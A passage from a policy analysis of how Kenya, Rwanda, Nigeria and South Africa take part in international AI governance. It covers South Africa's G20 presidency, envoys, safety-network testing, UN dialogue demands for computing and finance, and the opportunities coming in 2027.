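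The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" does not appear in the text, although a centre with that name helped produce it. The older framing persists in diplomacy. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Zimbabwe's minister described AI as a chance to "leapfrog stages of development" and said her country was not merely a spectator of "this revolution". Côte d'Ivoire's minister cited PwC's 2017 forecast of $15.7 trillion but attributed it to a recent study.

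### South Africa's year in charge of the G20

South Africa was the first African country to hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, which it held from December 2024 to November 2025. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation alongside the group's existing talks on the digital economy. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, told delegates at a joint meeting in Gqeberha that South Africa accepted the responsibility "on behalf of our country, our continent and the broader Global South".

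At a task force meeting in Cape Town, Minister Malatsi warned that without strong oversight, AI could "deepen inequality, amplify bias and erode trust", iAfrica reported. These social harms also dominate the ethics chapters of African strategies, and they only partly overlap with frontier risk.

Malatsi closed the digital working group's year by describing its aim as an "inclusive, secure" digital future that improves people's lives. The leaders' declaration from Johannesburg in November welcomed an "AI for Africa" initiative to support the African Union's strategy with computing power, skills and data. The United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, boycotted the summit, so other leaders could not try to persuade it there.

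The G20 presidency gave South Africa a chance to set the agenda, which it did not have at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. But South Africa had only its 2024 framework to show during the presidency, and without a finished policy it had less to offer other governments as an example.

### How a strategy becomes a negotiating position

A strategy can affect a country's diplomacy by deciding who represents it. Kenya has the clearest arrangement in practice. Its envoy, Thigo, has represented the country in the safety network and at the UN. Korir Sing'oei, the foreign ministry's most senior civil servant, credited Thigo and the ICT ministry with steering much of the UN work, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future*. An envoy can build up contacts and knowledge over several years, but a country that relies on one person may lose both when that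 person leaves.

Rwanda's Ingabire attended both the Bletchley summit and the UN dialogue almost three years later. This continuity helps a small country because foreign officials know whom to call. The new National AI Agency may now take over some of this work.

South Africa's arrangement is less clear. In July 2026, the office of the minister for women, youth and persons with disabilities announced the appointment of Mariéme Jamme as special envoy for technology and AI, according to SAnews' *South Africa appoints Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026). The communications department, meanwhile, was redrafting the AI policy. Four months later, officials told Parliament they had no mandate to discuss the redraft, so they could hardly have committed the country to anything abroad.

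A country also needs technical staff who can do the work that a forum discusses. In the safety network, this work is mostly measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes a shared list of good practices and open questions for automated tests of AI models. Network members met in 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference in Seoul. A diplomat can attend such a meeting, but would need technical training to follow a dispute about whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

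Kenya had no safety institute of its own when it joined the network, but it has still contributed. In 2025 it took part in a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which members tested two AI models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Few other members could judge whether a Kiswahili answer was safe. South Africa could judge answers in Zulu if it joined, and GPT-4's safeguards had proved weak in that language.

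Kenya may also find it easier to recruit evaluators in future. The International Science Council reports that Kenyan researchers are deliberately moving from applying AI to other problems towards foundational research on AI. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that officials and academics at Daystar University discussed the findings of the latest International AI Safety Report in September 2026. The meeting introduced the subject to some of the people who would have to staff an institute, though one meeting is not enough to create one.

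Staff and travel money matter because the meetings have multiplied. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a G7 summit in France, three gatherings in Geneva and a world AI conference in Shanghai, all within about six weeks. The American government can send a different team to each, but a ministry with only a few AI specialists has to choose, and its strategy could set out which meetings to skip. Kenya's strategy does not show how much the government planned to spend on international AI governance.

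The strategies seem to have most influenced what ministers say. At the UN, Kenya's ICT minister, William Kabogo, warned of "cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons, and mass surveillance". Kenya's strategy lists the same misuses, except for autonomous weapons. Kabogo also called for new sources of finance to build AI capacity in Africa.

Rwanda's policy begins with skills, infrastructure and data. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Ingabire told the Geneva dialogue that countries must prioritise "infrastructure, skills, and financing". She also asked for harmonised rules, because African companies struggle to expand when each market has different rules. She did not mention frontier risk, testing or incidents. In the same session, Germany's minister announced a national institute to evaluate advanced systems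 and called for safety from the first stage of design.

In both countries the speech matched the plan, which suggests that a line on safety testing in a national strategy would have a fair chance of being raised at an international meeting. However, published speeches may differ from private instructions, and ministers may raise other subjects in private.

### What the four ask for

The demands have become more specific since 2025. In February 2026, the Kenyan and Italian governments and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) held a forum in Nairobi, where they announced computing access for 130 African innovators. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) lists the subjects as climate resilience, food security and voice AI in local languages. In May, African leaders called for investment "across the full digital and AI stack", from infrastructure to applications, according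 to People Daily's *Forward summit declaration* (2026).

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supports much of this. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-backed network on AI capacity, Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. Saudi Arabia and Kenya initiated that network in 2025, and both Kenya and Rwanda have centres in it. Kenya also led the adoption of a resolution on AI and the environment at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. The assembly meets in Nairobi, which gives Kenya an advantage as host on that subject.

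Safety forums negotiate different things. The network works on testing, and the Seoul ministers discussed thresholds. Incident sharing was among the AI subjects at the June 2026 G7 summit, where Kenya was one of five partner countries. Still, most African demands correspond to something in those talks.

| Demand | What the Africa Declaration proposes | Nearest need in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Regional data centres with affordable access | Machines on which evaluators can run tests |
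| Finance | A $60 billion fund | Salaries for testers and incident teams |
| Data | Open African data sets | Test questions in African languages |
| Representation | An Africa AI Council and a scientific panel | A voice in setting risk thresholds |

The third column shows how an existing request could serve safety if a government earmarked part of it, though the declaration's signatories did not have this use in mind. For example, a regional data centre could reserve a small share of its computing time for a university team that tests models in Hausa.

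### Does access compete with safety?

ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. This finding covers governments worldwide, so it does not show what any of the four countries submitted. But in Geneva, Indonesia's minister described the order of priorities as "capacity before compliance", and Ingabire's speech followed much the same order.

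A minister who uses a few minutes at the podium to talk only about data centres has no time left to discuss incident reporting. The dialogue's results reflect this. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of agreement that the co-chairs identified: the promise of AI, the divides between countries, human rights and child protection, and international cooperation. Severe risk from frontier models is not among them, although the UN's own scientific panel had warned a week earlier that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

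The argument for treating access as a safety demand is that nobody can test a model without using it. The American government has agreements with five leading developers that let its specialists evaluate models before release, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' early access. An evaluator in Nairobi will usually have to wait for the public release, when people can already exploit any weakness in how the model handles Kiswahili.

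Computing power is just as unevenly spread. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving around 10% for everyone else, as Tanner and colleagues report. The panel also argued that the AI divide includes unequal ability to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. On this view, a government that asks for computers, data and trained people is asking for what it needs to check what foreign companies tell it.

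Thigo made a similar connection when Kenya joined the safety network. The envoy said the network would share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Membership was therefore partly a development policy for Kenya.

The second reading is sound in principle, but it gives too much credit to the requests that governments have made so far. The computing time announced in Nairobi was for start-ups and other innovators, and the published subjects did not include testing. Cloud credits for a farming app do not help a health ministry find out whether its chatbot is safe. A request for access becomes a safety demand when it names the testers, the models they need and when they need them, but little in the four governments' public record is that precise.

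The choice of forum makes this harder. African governments have the most votes at the UN, where the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The dialogue has no regulatory powers (Research ICT Africa, *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, 2026). In the safety network, by contrast, the United States and Britain do technical work with a few partners, and Kenya is the only one of the four countries that is a member.

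Rwanda and Nigeria also have access to the companies through the AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's President Paul Kagame helped to launch in July 2026. Nigeria is represented on the commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its declared priority is the 2.2 billion people without internet access rather than AI safety, but it puts both governments in regular contact with people who decide when frontier models are released and who gets to test them.

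### Openings in 2027

The second session of the UN dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The General Assembly has so far provided for no sessions after that one, so governments that want the dialogue to continue will have to argue for it there. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva, and about 30 UN members sent none. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the Bletchley series, also in Geneva, in 2027.

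Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office proposed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the compact cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The first three are close to what safety forums negotiate, and the last could include African demands on health, farming and skills.

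South Africa is the only G20 member among the four. It has had little recent chance to use its membership, because the United States, which chairs the group in 2026, announced that it would not invite South Africa. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda will depend on an invitation or on the African Union, which has been a full member since 2023. South Africa could therefore have a more direct say in the compact than these three, even though they signed at Bletchley and Seoul and it was absent from both.

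In theory, the timing suits South Africa, because its revised AI policy should reach Cabinet by March 2027, while Britain is still negotiating. The withdrawn draft included no duty to report AI incidents. If the redraft adds one and names a body to receive the reports, South African delegates could support the compact's disclosure rules with a working proposal. They could also ask the richer members to share incident reports with African regulators and pay for staff to act on them.
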